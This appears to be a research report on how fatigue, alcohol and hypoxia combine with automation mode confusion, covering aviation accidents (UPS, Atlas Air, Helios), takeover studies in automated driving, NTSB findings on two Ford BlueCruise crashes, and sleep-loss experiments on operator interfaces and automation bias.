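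Because of the leftover leg, the calculated path was meaningless. The computer showed a message about a break in the flight plan. The vertical deviation indicator, which shows how far the aircraft is from the path, would have been stuck at the top of its scale, which meant the jet was more than 200 feet too low. The pilots had reached the start of the final descent at 2,500 feet, 200 feet above the minimum for that point. Both knew they were too high, but neither recognised that the indicator was wrong.

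The autopilot therefore never engaged the profile mode, and the descent did not begin. The captain switched to vertical speed mode, in which the autopilot descends at the rate the pilot sets without following a set path. He did not tell the first officer. She noticed the change about seven seconds after she finished the landing checklist, and shortly afterwards the captain increased the rate of descent to 1,500 feet a minute.

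The switch changed the procedure as well as the autopilot's behaviour. In a profile approach, 1,200 feet is a decision altitude, at which the pilots must either see the runway or climb away. In vertical speed mode, the approach became what pilots call "dive and drive", in which the crew descends to 1,200 feet, levels off and looks for the runway. After the switch, the captain still referred to 1,200 feet as the decision altitude. Perhaps he was still following the old procedure in the new mode, though one phrase is slight evidence for that. Even if he was, that can't explain the whole accident, because under both procedures the crew was not allowed to go below 1,200 feet without seeing the runway.

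The pilots had little time to catch the error. The first officer made the required call at 1,000 feet above the airport. At 1,500 feet a minute, the jet needed only about 18 seconds to descend from there to the minimum altitude. She did not call out that they were approaching the minimum or that they had reached it, and the captain did not level off. Both pilots looked out of the window at some point. They expected to come out of the cloud at about 1,000 feet because UPS's software had removed a remark about the variable cloud base from their weather report.

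About 250 feet above the ground, an automated voice warned that the jet was descending too fast, and the captain began to slow the descent. About three and a half seconds later, he reported seeing the runway. The jet was still descending at about 1,000 feet a minute when it hit the trees. Its systems could also have announced the minimum altitude and a height of 400 or 500 feet above the ground, but UPS had not activated those calls.

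### How the two pilots had slept

*'Sooo tired'* (Werfelman, 2014) quotes the NTSB's reconstruction of each pilot's rest. The captain had told colleagues that the schedules were "killing" him, but he had had at least seven days off after each of his last three trips. His wife said he had slept well on the two nights before the trip. He napped before going on duty on 12 August and had 80 minutes available in a crew sleep room. After almost four hours of duty early the next morning, he had 14.5 hours off, with three opportunities to sleep totaling about 9.75 hours.

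The first officer normally slept nine to ten and a half hours a night when off duty. During a 62-hour layover she visited a friend in Houston, slept about six and a half hours on the first night, and kept a daytime schedule. About 90 minutes before reporting for duty on the evening of 12 August, she texted a friend that she was "getting sooo tired". When she reported, she had probably been awake for about 13 hours and had nine and a half hours of work ahead of her.

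She finished that shift at 05:53 on 13 August, with a sleep debt that investigators put at more than nine hours. She then had 14 and a half hours off, with two opportunities to sleep that totaled about five and a half hours, and she spent more than four hours of the afternoon out of her room. She texted that she had fallen asleep on every leg the night before. After two more flights, she had almost two hours in a sleep room at Louisville. On the way to Birmingham she told the captain that she had slept but had been tired when the alarm went off, and he did not ask whether she was fit to fly.

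The NTSB was more certain that the first officer was fatigued than that the captain was. It found that she was fatigued from both lost sleep and the time of night, but said only that fatigue due to the time of night "may have been present" for the captain. It attributed his errors to confusion about why the profile had not engaged, his belief that the jet was too high, and his failure to follow procedures, and noted that he had flown nonprecision approaches poorly in training. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* lists the first officer's fatigue as a separate contributing factor, but lists fatigue as only one possible reason, along with distraction and confusion, for the captain's deficiencies.

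The finding about the first officer goes further than most official statements about joint causes. The NTSB wrote that her fatigue, "when combined with the time compression and the change in approach modes", likely resulted in her errors. The finding combines impairment with a mid-task change of configuration. However, it is a judgement about one flight, and nobody can rerun the approach with a rested first officer. A rested first officer would still have learned of the mode change late and had 18 seconds for her calls.

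Her missed calls look more like lapses of attention than like the difficulty abandoning a plan that sleep-deprived volunteers showed in the laboratory. The captain had to revise the plan when the profile mode failed. He had had the chance to sleep nearly ten hours and had flown the A300 for 3,265 hours, compared with her 403. The mode problem thus began with the better-rested and more experienced pilot, and the clearest evidence of fatigue is in the pilot who failed to catch it. This fits the hypothesis that the interface causes the slip and impairment stops people from correcting it, although here the two failures involved different pilots.

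### Does mode confusion need an impaired operator?

Atlas Air flight 3591 seems at first to help answer this question, because neither pilot noticed a major mode change and the NTSB did not list fatigue as a cause. On 23 February 2019, the Boeing 767 freighter was descending towards Houston with the first officer flying and the autopilot and autothrottle on. At 12:38:31, at about 6,300 feet and 40 miles from the airport, the aircraft went into go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing and climb away. Nobody had meant to select that mode.

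The NTSB's best explanation is that the first officer's wrist or watch touched a go-around switch. Atlas pilots kept a hand on the speedbrake lever while the speedbrakes were out. From the first officer's seat on the right, this puts the left hand and wrist under the thrust levers, close to one of these switches. Light turbulence could have moved his arm the short distance to the switch. Unlike the pilot in the state diagram above, who turned a wheel on purpose, the first officer probably didn't know that he had touched a control.

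The mode display at the top of each pilot's attitude indicator changed from "THR HLD / SPD / HDG SEL / CMD" to "GA / GA / GA / CMD", with a temporary box around each "GA". The engines sped up and the nose rose from about one degree below the horizon to four degrees above it. Both pilots had been expecting thrust to increase and the nose to rise slightly, but not until the autopilot leveled off at 3,000 feet. Five seconds after the mode changed, someone retracted the speedbrakes, as the crew would have done when leveling off. The NTSB thought the first officer did this instinctively when he heard and felt the thrust increase. He was probably behaving as if the autopilot were leveling off, although the aircraft was in go-around mode.

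This was worse than an ordinary mode error. The aircraft was probably in cloud, and strong acceleration without a visible horizon can feel exactly like the nose pitching up, an effect called the somatogravic illusion. The first officer pushed the control column forward, cried out that they were stalling when they were not, and kept pushing. The captain had been talking to the controller and setting up the approach, and he did not ask "what's goin' on?" until 25 seconds after the mode change. By then the aircraft was in a steep dive. It hit the ground seven seconds later, killing both pilots and a third travelling in the cockpit.

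The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the first officer's inappropriate response to the accidental mode change. It also cited the captain's poor monitoring and failures in hiring and record-keeping that had let the first officer reach that position despite a long history of training problems. Instructors at several airlines had described the first officer as impulsive when something unexpected happened.

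The NTSB had "insufficient information" to decide whether either pilot was tired. Both had worked from 01:57 to 08:31 the day before and then started a day shift at 08:38 on the day of the crash. The investigators noted that such a switch can disrupt the body clock and restrict sleep, but the pilots' hours of duty had been low and nobody could establish when they had slept. Tests of the first officer's tissue found no alcohol or drugs, and the captain's remains were unsuitable for testing. This report does not count the illusion as operator impairment, because any healthy pilot can experience it.

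Flight 3591 therefore can't serve as a clear example of mode confusion in an unimpaired crew. Other evidence better shows that mode confusion doesn't require impairment. The NTSB cites research from 2000 showing that pilots can miss changes in the displayed mode, especially unexpected ones. Pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment also lost track of modes, although the experiment did not deprive them of sleep. The formal analysis supports this too, because the confusion it describes depends only on the design and an ordinary mental model, so it will also affect rested people.

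Accidental go-arounds are also usually harmless. NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents held 11 reports of them between 1990 and 2017 on aircraft other than the 767. Every crew recovered, though one Boeing 747 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Crews who crash do not file reports, so these cases are weak evidence of how often crews recover. In 1989 an Airbus A300 crew at Helsinki corrected the aircraft's trim at once and recovered. In 1994 the crew of another A300, approaching Nagoya in Japan, fought the autopilot to continue the landing until the aircraft was badly out of trim. It pitched up, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. Both events began with the same kind of accidental mode change, so the outcome depended on how the crew responded.

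### Helios flight 522

On Helios Airways flight 522, a wrongly set mode caused the impairment, whereas in the accidents described so far, any impairment came before the mode change. The Boeing 737 left Larnaca, Cyprus, for Prague via Athens on the morning of 14 August 2005 with 121 people on board. Both pilots had been off duty for the previous two days.

Before the flight, an engineer had checked the cabin for pressure leaks, a test that requires turning the pressurisation selector from automatic to manual. He told investigators that he had turned it back. The maintenance procedure ended with a general instruction to return the aircraft to its initial condition and did not mention the selector. Greek investigators concluded from the way the cabin pressure fell that the system could not have been in automatic mode at take-off.

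The crew could have noticed that the selector was in manual during the preflight checks, the checklist that followed, or another checklist after take-off. The word "MANUAL" was lit on the overhead panel, but in green, which pilots associate with normal operation. Pilots perform the 40 to 80 preflight actions from memory, and the selector is almost always in automatic. The investigators thought the pilots may have looked straight at the light without seeing it, as people commonly do when they expect nothing unusual.

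In manual mode, nothing adjusted the valve that lets air out of the cabin, and it stayed open. As the aircraft climbed through about 12,000 feet, a horn sounded to warn of low cabin pressure. The 737 used the same horn on the ground to warn that it was not properly set for take-off. Most pilots hear the horn only on the ground, and the practised response is to pull back the throttles. Within half a minute, someone briefly disconnected the autopilot and then the autothrottle and pulled the throttles back. The captain radioed the airline's operations centre and, according to the dispatcher, reported a take-off configuration warning.

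A take-off warning makes no sense in the air, but the crew had a practised response to that sound and very little experience of its other meaning. A signal with two meanings can mislead operators in the same way as a control with two effects. The error also resembles negative transfer, except that the old response and the new situation belonged to the same aircraft. When the warning sounded, the cabin air was about as thin as at 10,000 feet, where lack of oxygen has only mild effects on a healthy person, so the first misreading was probably an ordinary error by an unimpaired crew.

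The chance to correct it then shrank quickly. The equipment cooling began failing in the thin air at around the same time as the passengers' oxygen masks dropped. A master caution light came on, but it covered both faults and could have meant either. The captain asked the engineer on the ground about the cooling. The engineer, who remembered using the pressurisation panel that morning, asked him to confirm that it was set to automatic. The captain replied by asking where the circuit breakers for the cooling were.

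Nobody knows why the captain did not pursue the engineer's question. The horn was still sounding, because the button that silences it is beside the pressurisation panel and the pilots would not have thought to press it until they recognised the problem. The captain was German and the engineer British, and some witnesses thought they had trouble understanding each other. The captain was also fixated on the cooling fault. By then the aircraft was well above 18,000 feet, and lack of oxygen had probably begun to affect his thinking. No cockpit recording of the climb survives, so investigators could not tell which of these factors were responsible.

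The last transmission ended as the aircraft passed 28,900 feet, less than eight minutes after the horn first sounded. The pilots, who never put on their oxygen masks, lost consciousness. The autopilot took the aircraft up to 34,000 feet, flew it to Athens and circled there until the fuel ran out. Nobody survived. According to the FAA's *Helios Airways Flight 52, HCY522*, the accident cast doubt on the assumption that one horn could safely serve for both warnings, and led to design changes in the 737's cockpit.

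A mode error can worsen hypoxia, whereas it does not make a tired pilot more tired. On flight 522, the crew climbed about 2,000 feet for each minute they spent on the wrong diagnosis, which left them with less oxygen and less ability to reconsider. Estimating the risks of hypoxia and a wrong setting separately and then adding or multiplying them would make no sense, because on this flight the setting caused the hypoxia.

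## What happens when an impaired person has to take back control?

The pilots of Helios flight 522 had less than eight minutes to take control of the cabin pressure, which they thought the automatic system was controlling. Drivers whose cars steer themselves may get only a few seconds, and some are already drunk or exhausted when they set off.

The driver's task depends on the kind of automation. Partial driving automation (Level 2 on the scale from the engineering standards body SAE International) steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and steps in unprompted. With conditional automation (Level 3), the driver may read or watch a film, and has to take over only when the car signals. Researchers have mostly tested impaired drivers in simulated Level 3 cars, which sound a warning. The cars in the two fatal crashes that the NTSB reported on in March 2026 were at Level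 2, and neither driver got a usable warning of the stopped vehicle ahead.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading messages in a Level 3 car at 72 mph when a chime sounds because roadworks have closed the lane ahead. She has to notice the chime, look up, work out which lane is closed and whether anyone is beside her, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it. Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues (2022), in *PADA-AD Test*, built a simulator test on nearly the same sequence, which they divide into perception, awareness, decision and action. Grabbing the wheel quickly isn't enough in any of the test's 12 motorway scenarios, because the driver has to understand the traffic before choosing what to do.

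UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, tested 60 people aged 20 to 76 in a simulator after a highly distracting automated drive and reported the results in *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*. The table shows the time by which 90% of them had completed each action, and how far a car travels in that time at 72 mph.

| Action | Time for 90% of drivers | Distance at 72 mph |
|---|---|---|
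| Looked at the road again | 3–4 s | 100–130 m |
| Had hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s | 190–225 m |
| Switched off the automation | 7–8 s | 225–260 m |

None of these actions shows that the driver understood what was happening on the road. She can have her hands on the wheel while she is still looking for the van beside her, so a fast takeover may be a bad one. Researchers therefore usually measure both how long people take to regain control and how well they drive afterwards.

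Whether a takeover succeeds also depends on the time available, which Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) call the time budget in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. If the budget is ten seconds and a driver needs eight when unimpaired, an impairment that slows her by three seconds makes the takeover one second late.

Different impairments probably affect different steps of taking back control. A sleepy driver may miss the chime if it sounds during a lapse or a microsleep, and a driver who is asleep has to wake up first. Alcohol seems to affect every step, since Dong, Lee and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Effects of Alcohol Consumption on Manual and Automated Driving* that it impairs a driver's ability to process information at every stage.

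Lost sleep probably does the most harm to a driver's understanding of the road, because she has to remember where several vehicles are while she looks from one mirror to another. *Highly automated driving*, a study published in December 2025, tested people's attention and mental control and then recorded who collided with something during a takeover. Working memory was the best predictor of success, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. It was also the first ability to decline in the pilots researchers studied during long periods awake. But the 2025 study compared people of different ability, so it doesn't show how one person's performance changes between rested and tired.

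But in the same study, people with stronger inhibitory control, who are better at holding back a response, were more likely to collide. Sleep loss weakened this ability in several experiments, so this result alone would suggest that tiredness could help at one step of taking back control. Perhaps acting at once helps people avoid a sudden obstacle but leads to errors on a changed control panel, where the first action that comes to mind is the wrong one.

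### Alcohol and the request to take over

The main experiment on alcohol, *Effect of different alcohol levels on take-over performance in conditionally automated driving* (Wiedemann, Naujoks and colleagues, 2018), tested 36 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator on a placebo and at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05% and 0.08%. The drivers did a simple side task that kept their attention off the road while the automation drove, and then they had to take over.

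At 0.08%, the drivers took longer to get back into driving and had worse control of their speed and lane position on several measures. At 0.05%, fewer measures got worse, and the differences were not statistically significant.

The second result doesn't show that 0.05% is safe. An experiment with 36 people can easily miss a modest effect, and earlier research found slower reactions at even lower doses. Wiedemann and colleagues also wanted later studies to use more demanding side tasks. The volunteers were probably better prepared to take over than many impaired drivers. MedPath's *Highly automated driving under alcohol*, a registry entry that matches the experiment, limited it to moderate drinkers who had passed a screening for alcohol abuse and completed simulator training. They also knew they would be asked to take over, which a driver on the way home from a bar may not be thinking about.

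Wiedemann and colleagues also suggest, though their experiment did not test this, that people who misunderstand their role as a fallback may feel freer to drink before driving an automated car. Automation would then increase the number of impaired drivers, in addition to any effect it has on how each of them drives.

### Automation can make a rested driver sleepy

A driver who starts the trip rested can become tired along the way. Vogelpohl and colleagues (2019), in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, put 60 drivers in a simulator for about an hour. Some steered manually and others used automation. Within each group, some drivers arrived short of sleep, while the others' fatigue came mainly from the monotonous drive.

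Drivers using automation showed facial signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes. Manual drivers showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes. Several people in the automated group closed their eyes for long periods. This fits Bainbridge's point that it is hard to keep watching when little happens.

When asked to take back control, the sleep-deprived drivers took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch off the automation, compared with 2.4 seconds for the drivers tired only by the long drive. At 72 mph, a car travels about 26 metres in the extra 0.8 seconds. Roughly three in ten of the sleep-deprived drivers accounted for the difference because they were much slower, while the rest responded normally. Drivers coming out of automation were also slower than manual drivers to check their speed, and more of them stayed behind a braking vehicle when they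 could have overtaken it.

Other experiments are more reassuring about the takeover itself. In *From partial and high automation to manual driving*, Naujoks, Höfling and colleagues (2018) had 64 people drive for one or two hours with partial or high automation. The drivers were allowed to use their own smartphones and readily did. The length of the drive did not affect how well they took over. In a doctoral dissertation, Radlmayr likewise found that long automated drives changed the driver's state without making takeovers worse.

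At least two explanations could reconcile these results with Vogelpohl's. The phones may have kept Naujoks's drivers awake. A loud takeover request may also rouse a drowsy person well enough for the few seconds that an experiment measures, especially if that person slept normally the night before. The evidence that people become drowsy during automation is stronger than the evidence that drowsiness harms takeovers, and the harm is clearest in people who were already short of sleep.

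Watching a Level 2 car drive itself is dull and may make the driver drowsy, but using a phone to stay awake is a poor remedy because it takes the driver's eyes off the road they are supposed to be watching. The NTSB cites several studies of real driving in which people using partial automation used their phones and dashboard screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when driving manually.

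### Waking up to drive

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) mention in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* that some people nap illicitly while using Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that needs supervision. Their experiment instead simulated a car that allows the driver to sleep and then wakes them.

Twenty-four volunteers, who had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, came to the simulator in the evening. They pressed a button on the steering wheel, the seat reclined to 45 degrees, and they tried to sleep through automated drives of 20, 40 and 60 minutes. Then the seat came upright, a voice asked them to take over, and a warning tone sounded every five seconds. They had 30 seconds before the car stopped. They took over on a straight, empty country road and drove on through a town for five to ten minutes. Scalp electrodes recorded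 whether each person was awake, in the lightest stage of sleep (N1), or in a deeper stage (N2 or N3) when the request came.

The length of the nap made little difference, but the stage of sleep did. People woken from N2 or N3 made more driving errors than people who had been awake when the request came. Takeover time, however, was clearly longer only after N1, the lightest sleep. After the deeper stages there was only a trend that did not reach significance. Judging the takeovers by time alone would therefore make light sleep look like a bigger problem than deep sleep.

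That ranking of the sleep stages may be unreliable. The sample was small, and experimenters can't assign people to a stage of sleep, so those who were in N1 may have differed from the rest in other ways. Tomzig and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who had just woken lost more speed than accuracy, almost the opposite of what these drivers did after deep sleep. The most likely explanation is that the takeover was easy. Pressing a button on an empty road requires noticing and acting but very little understanding, so people could do it half awake. Errors appeared in the town, where driving was harder.

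In their 2025 analysis, Tomzig and colleagues compared signs of alertness in the brain and the body. After waking from N2 or N3 sleep, the drivers' brains still showed the slow waves typical of sleep, but their hearts beat faster than when they had been awake. The researchers suspect that stress raised their heart rates. If they are right, a monitoring system that relied on heart rate could mistake a driver who had just woken for an alert one.

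All the volunteers were short of sleep, even in the drives where they stayed awake, so the study measures how much waking up impairs people who are already sleep-deprived. It doesn't show how a well-rested person would cope. But 30 seconds is a very short time to recover after waking, given that aviation guidelines tell pilots to wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty.

Tomzig and colleagues mention a 2011 case in which an Air Canada first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking from a nap. He saw another aircraft, thought it was on a collision course, and pushed his own plane's nose down, injuring passengers. Canadian investigators found that there had been no danger of collision. He had noticed the aircraft, decided what to do and acted within seconds, but he had misunderstood the situation.

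### The Philadelphia crash

At 03:16 on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E north on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in hands-free mode. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and drove it into the Prius. Both other drivers died, and the Ford driver had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), neither she nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

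She told police that she had been drinking. A hospital took a sample about three and a half hours after the crash and measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in her serum, the liquid part of the blood. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided this figure by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash, at between 0.01 and 0.025 an hour, giving a blood alcohol concentration of 0.14% to 0.19% at the time of the crash. This is around twice the highest dose in Wiedemann's experiment and well above Pennsylvania's legal standard of 0.08%.

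The estimate assumes she had finished absorbing the alcohol by then. Another sample contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, at a level that could result from recent use or, in a frequent user, much earlier use. The crash also happened during the body's night-time low in alertness, though the NTSB did not name fatigue as a cause.

The evidence that she was using her phone is good but indirect. A camera on the steering column photographed her two seconds before impact, sitting upright with both eyes open and facing forward. Her left hand was around a dark, straight-edged object at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment, but investigators never got access to the phone, so they couldn't check whether she was using it in another way.

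The speed limit was 45 mph because of roadworks, and BlueCruise was holding a steady 71 to 72. At that speed, an unobstructed Elantra would have been in view for about 5 seconds, compared with nearly 8 at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis may have blocked the view, because it had been ahead of the Ford in the same lane and swerved round the stopped cars shortly before the crash. The Ford's BlueCruise module saved only the last two seconds of data, so the NTSB couldn't tell how long the Genesis had hidden the Elantra.

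The car's safety systems were unlikely to work at this speed. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a car, and braking for no reason is also dangerous. Automatic emergency braking could in principle still have worked, but the sensors did not identify a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, and then with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. The software requested a collision warning in the final 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

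The driver never got the takeover request that starts every takeover in the experiments. Wiedemann's volunteers were slower to respond to a request at 0.08% blood alcohol, but she had to realise without one that the automation was not going to stop. Nine in ten of UDV's distracted drivers needed 6 to 7 seconds to get their hands and feet in place, and she had 5 at most. The comparison is rough, because her forearms were already resting on the wheel and UDV's drivers had been free to ignore the road.

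The NTSB attributed her failure to respond to impairment from alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. It listed the speeding and Ford's decision not to tie its speed-limiting feature to BlueCruise as contributing factors. In its findings, it called impairment, disengagement and speed "potentially interacting factors", but it did not explain how they would interact.

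A drunk driver steering by hand tends to drift and weave, which may frighten her into slowing down or lead another motorist to call the police. BlueCruise held the lane and speed steadily, so the car's movement would have given the driver no sign that she was unfit to drive. Alcohol may also have made it seem reasonable to look at a phone at 72 mph in roadworks. Both ideas are inferences that the evidence from one crash can't test.

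### Ford's five-second timer

When BlueCruise is on, a driver monitoring system uses the camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. It alerts the driver after they look away from the road ahead for 5 seconds straight. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there first, and a chime follows 3 seconds later. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. If the driver still doesn't look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop.

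The weakness is in how the timer resets. A single forward gaze of 0.2 seconds usually starts the 5 seconds again. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. At 72 mph the car travels 32.2 metres a second, so each look away covers about 154 metres:

4.8 s × 32.2 m/s ≈ 154 m

In a minute of driving like this, the driver would look at the road for 2.4 seconds, in twelve separate glances, and elsewhere for 57.6 seconds. This is the limit the design allows, and nobody has recorded a driver doing it. But a driver who looks away far less can still miss a stopped car. In a simulator study cited by the NTSB, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking away for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after looking away for less than 1.1 seconds. They also collided more often after the longer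 looks.

In Philadelphia the timer probably wasn't running. The system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. NTSB investigators had a man sit in the same model of car, in the same posture, and look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified him as looking at the windscreen every time. The camera sits on the steering column, facing the driver, so an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen is outside its view.

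The monitoring would not have recognised her drinking either, since Ford designed it to detect distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. A separate feature, Driver Alert System, was designed to detect drowsiness and reduced alertness from irregularities in steering, so it operates only when the driver is steering. Turning on BlueCruise therefore removed the car's only check for sleepiness at a time when, on Vogelpohl's evidence, people get sleepy faster.

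### A similar crash without a drunk driver

Eight days earlier, another Mach-E in hands-free mode had hit a stationary Honda on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E's driver, a 44-year-old man, was following directions to a charging station. Police checked him at the scene and found no signs of intoxication, and the NTSB found nothing to suggest that he was tired. He had driven the car more than 11,000 miles, so the system was not new to him.

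In the last 5 seconds, the monitoring system recorded him looking at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. None of the looks away was long enough to bring him near an alert, though the system had alerted him twice in the previous half-minute for longer ones. The NTSB estimated that his eyes were off the road for a total of 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and it recommended that Ford's system count accumulated glances as well as single long ones.

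| | Philadelphia | San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| State of the Ford driver | Estimated 0.14–0.19% alcohol, possibly cannabis | No signs of intoxication, no evidence of fatigue |
| Speed and limit | 72 mph in a 45 mph zone | 75 mph in a 70 mph zone |
| Distraction | Probably a phone | Navigation screen |
| Time the stopped car was in view | At most about 5 s | About 12 s |
| Last attention alert | 26 s before impact | 8 s before impact |
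| System's rating in the last 5 s | Attentive, high confidence | Attentive, medium to high confidence |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The San Antonio driver failed to take over from hands-free automation even though he was unimpaired. His task was also easier than the Philadelphia driver's, because the road was lit and straight and he had more than twice as long to see the car. Alcohol may still have made a difference in Philadelphia. A driver who drinks and then looks at a phone has two reasons to miss a stopped car, and removing one of them might or might not have prevented the crash.

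Drivers just ahead of both Fords avoided the stationary cars. In San Antonio, a woman in a Chevrolet without cruise control moved quickly into the next lane. In Philadelphia, the Genesis driver swerved in time, although she then lost control and hit the barriers. Someone watching the road could therefore have avoided both stopped cars, at least at the speeds those two drivers were going.

Impairment also mattered in the San Antonio crash, but the impaired driver was the man killed in the other car. His blood alcohol concentration was 0.326%, about four times the Texas legal limit, and the NTSB thought this might be why he had stopped in the middle lane of a highway.

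To separate the effects of alcohol and automation, researchers would have to test the same people drunk and sober, with hands-free driving on and off. Wiedemann and colleagues varied the alcohol but measured only takeovers, so their results don't show whether alcohol impairs drivers more when they take over from automation than when they have been steering all along.

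## What do experiments find when they vary sleep loss and the interface together?

Most of the driving simulator studies changed the driver's condition and kept the car the same. A few experiments on sleep loss have varied the interface too, mostly with a simulated life-support system or ship's bridge. Tired volunteers usually kept up the main job, but they worked harder, slowed down or neglected side tasks. Sleep loss and a poor interface sometimes seemed to worsen each other's effects, but on one measure they did less harm together than expected from their separate effects.

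### The compensatory control model

Sleep-deprived people often do well on demanding work, and Harrison and Horne described extra effort as part of the usual explanation. The psychologist Robert Hockey developed this idea into the compensatory control model, a general account of work under stress. In this model, people have a limited supply of effort and choose, more or less deliberately, which goals to protect with it. Sauer's doctoral thesis, *Human Skill Maintenance in Complex Work Environments* (1997), which Hockey supervised, describes four ways the strain can show.

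Performance on the main task may get worse, but this is rare at work because the consequences of a serious failure are so great. More often, people accept a lower standard, use an easier method or let side tasks slide. They may also maintain their performance by trying harder, which releases stress hormones and can damage their health if it goes on for long. Sometimes the effect appears only after the work is over, when the tired person does the next job in whatever way takes the least effort.

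On a bad night, the control-room operator might therefore keep the process within its limits but let the log fall behind, or she might keep up with both and go home exhausted. In either case, a supervisor who looked only at the process readings would think the shift was normal.

On this model, fatigue and a clumsy interface draw on the same supply of effort, so an interface that does part of the work should help tired people most, and one that adds work should hurt them most. But the model is hard to refute because people choose what to neglect, and it doesn't predict exactly what they will choose. It fits whether tired people check a machine's advice less, to save effort, or more, to protect the main task.

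The effects of two sources of strain do not always add together, either. Sauer cites 1963 work by Wilkinson in which noise and sleep loss each impaired performance on certain tasks. But noise did less harm to people who had lost sleep, perhaps because it helped keep them awake.

### Panels that unlock only during an alarm

Sauer tested the model with a computer simulation of the system that keeps a spacecraft's air breathable. Hockey, Wastell and Sauer published what appears to be the same experiment in 1998. Sixteen people, most of them science and engineering postgraduates, had to keep oxygen, carbon dioxide and air pressure within limits while parts of the system failed. They also had to click on each alarm, write down tank levels every four minutes without a reminder, save oxygen, and log each fault and its cause.

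With the open interface, people could look at any reading and use any control at any time. The restricted interface hid the main readings and locked the controls until an alarm appeared. Everyone trained for about six hours and then worked four two-hour sessions, one for each combination of sleep and interface. Before two of the sessions, they stayed awake all night under supervision, and they started work at nine in the morning.

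Neither sleep loss nor the interface measurably affected the main task of keeping the cabin air within limits. Air readings were outside their limits 13.2% of the time after a sleepless night and 12.5% after normal sleep. But the sleepless volunteers rated their effort about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, checked the cabin readings less often and made more control actions. The extra actions were all simple on-off switching, which lets a person react to a problem without predicting how the system will behave. Sauer suggests that because they checked less, they noticed problems later and then had more to correct.

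Sleep loss and the interface interacted in two of the side tasks. People took 14.5 seconds on average to answer alarms with the restricted interface and 7.0 seconds with the open one, and sleep loss widened the gap. The two conditions appear to have made each other worse, but part of the delay may have been deliberate. Some participants admitted afterwards that they had left alarms unanswered because an active alarm kept the panels unlocked.

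The other interaction was in diagnosis. The table shows the share of faults that people identified correctly.

| | Open interface | Restricted interface |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sleep | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| One night without sleep | 58.7% | 64.3% |

Compared with the best result, 71.8%, sleep loss alone cost 13.1 percentage points and the restricted interface alone cost 9.3. If the two losses had added up, tired people with the restricted interface would have identified 49.4% of faults:

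71.8 − 13.1 − 9.3 = 49.4

They actually identified 64.3%, so on this measure sleep loss and the locked panels together did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. Sauer's explanation is that only alert people benefited from the open interface. Tired people had too little capacity left to look for faults, so locking the panels took away something they weren't using.

This doesn't make the restricted interface a good choice for tired crews. They scored only 5.6 points higher with it than with the open one, a small difference in a group of 16. A safer conclusion is that designers who give operators more information and control can't count on the benefit lasting through a sleepless night.

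All participants had practised with both interfaces before the test, so the experiment compared a better design with a worse one. It did not show what happens when a familiar interface changes.

### Tired people checked the machine more

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology published an experiment in 2011 that found tired operators were less prone to automation bias, which means following a machine's output without enough checking. Many people reasonably assume that tired operators trust machines more, because checking a computer's advice takes effort and tired people have little to spare.

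Thirty-two engineering students learned to run a life-support simulation with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. For half the students, the aid named the fault and left the repair to them. For the other half, it also carried out the whole repair if they confirmed it. Each student worked one session from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and another from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first.

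Each session had five 40-minute blocks. The students worked without the aid in the first and last blocks and with it in the other three. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses, which they could do by clicking on the relevant tank levels, valve flows and graphs. Every diagnosis was correct until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when the aid gave a wrong one. Half the students received the wrong diagnosis during the day and half at night.

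Seven of the 16 daytime students accepted the wrong diagnosis, but only one of the 16 tired students did. Before that, the tired students had also checked more carefully. At night, they took an average of 22.7 seconds to send a repair order, compared with 19.6 for the daytime students, and looked at 97% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92%. The seven daytime students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked 61.5% of the necessary readings for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had checked them all.

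The researchers suggest that tired people take more care because they know they are impaired, citing evidence that sleep loss makes people less willing to take risks. Checking may also have helped the students stay awake. If so, the extra care might disappear when an operator is busy enough to stay awake without it.

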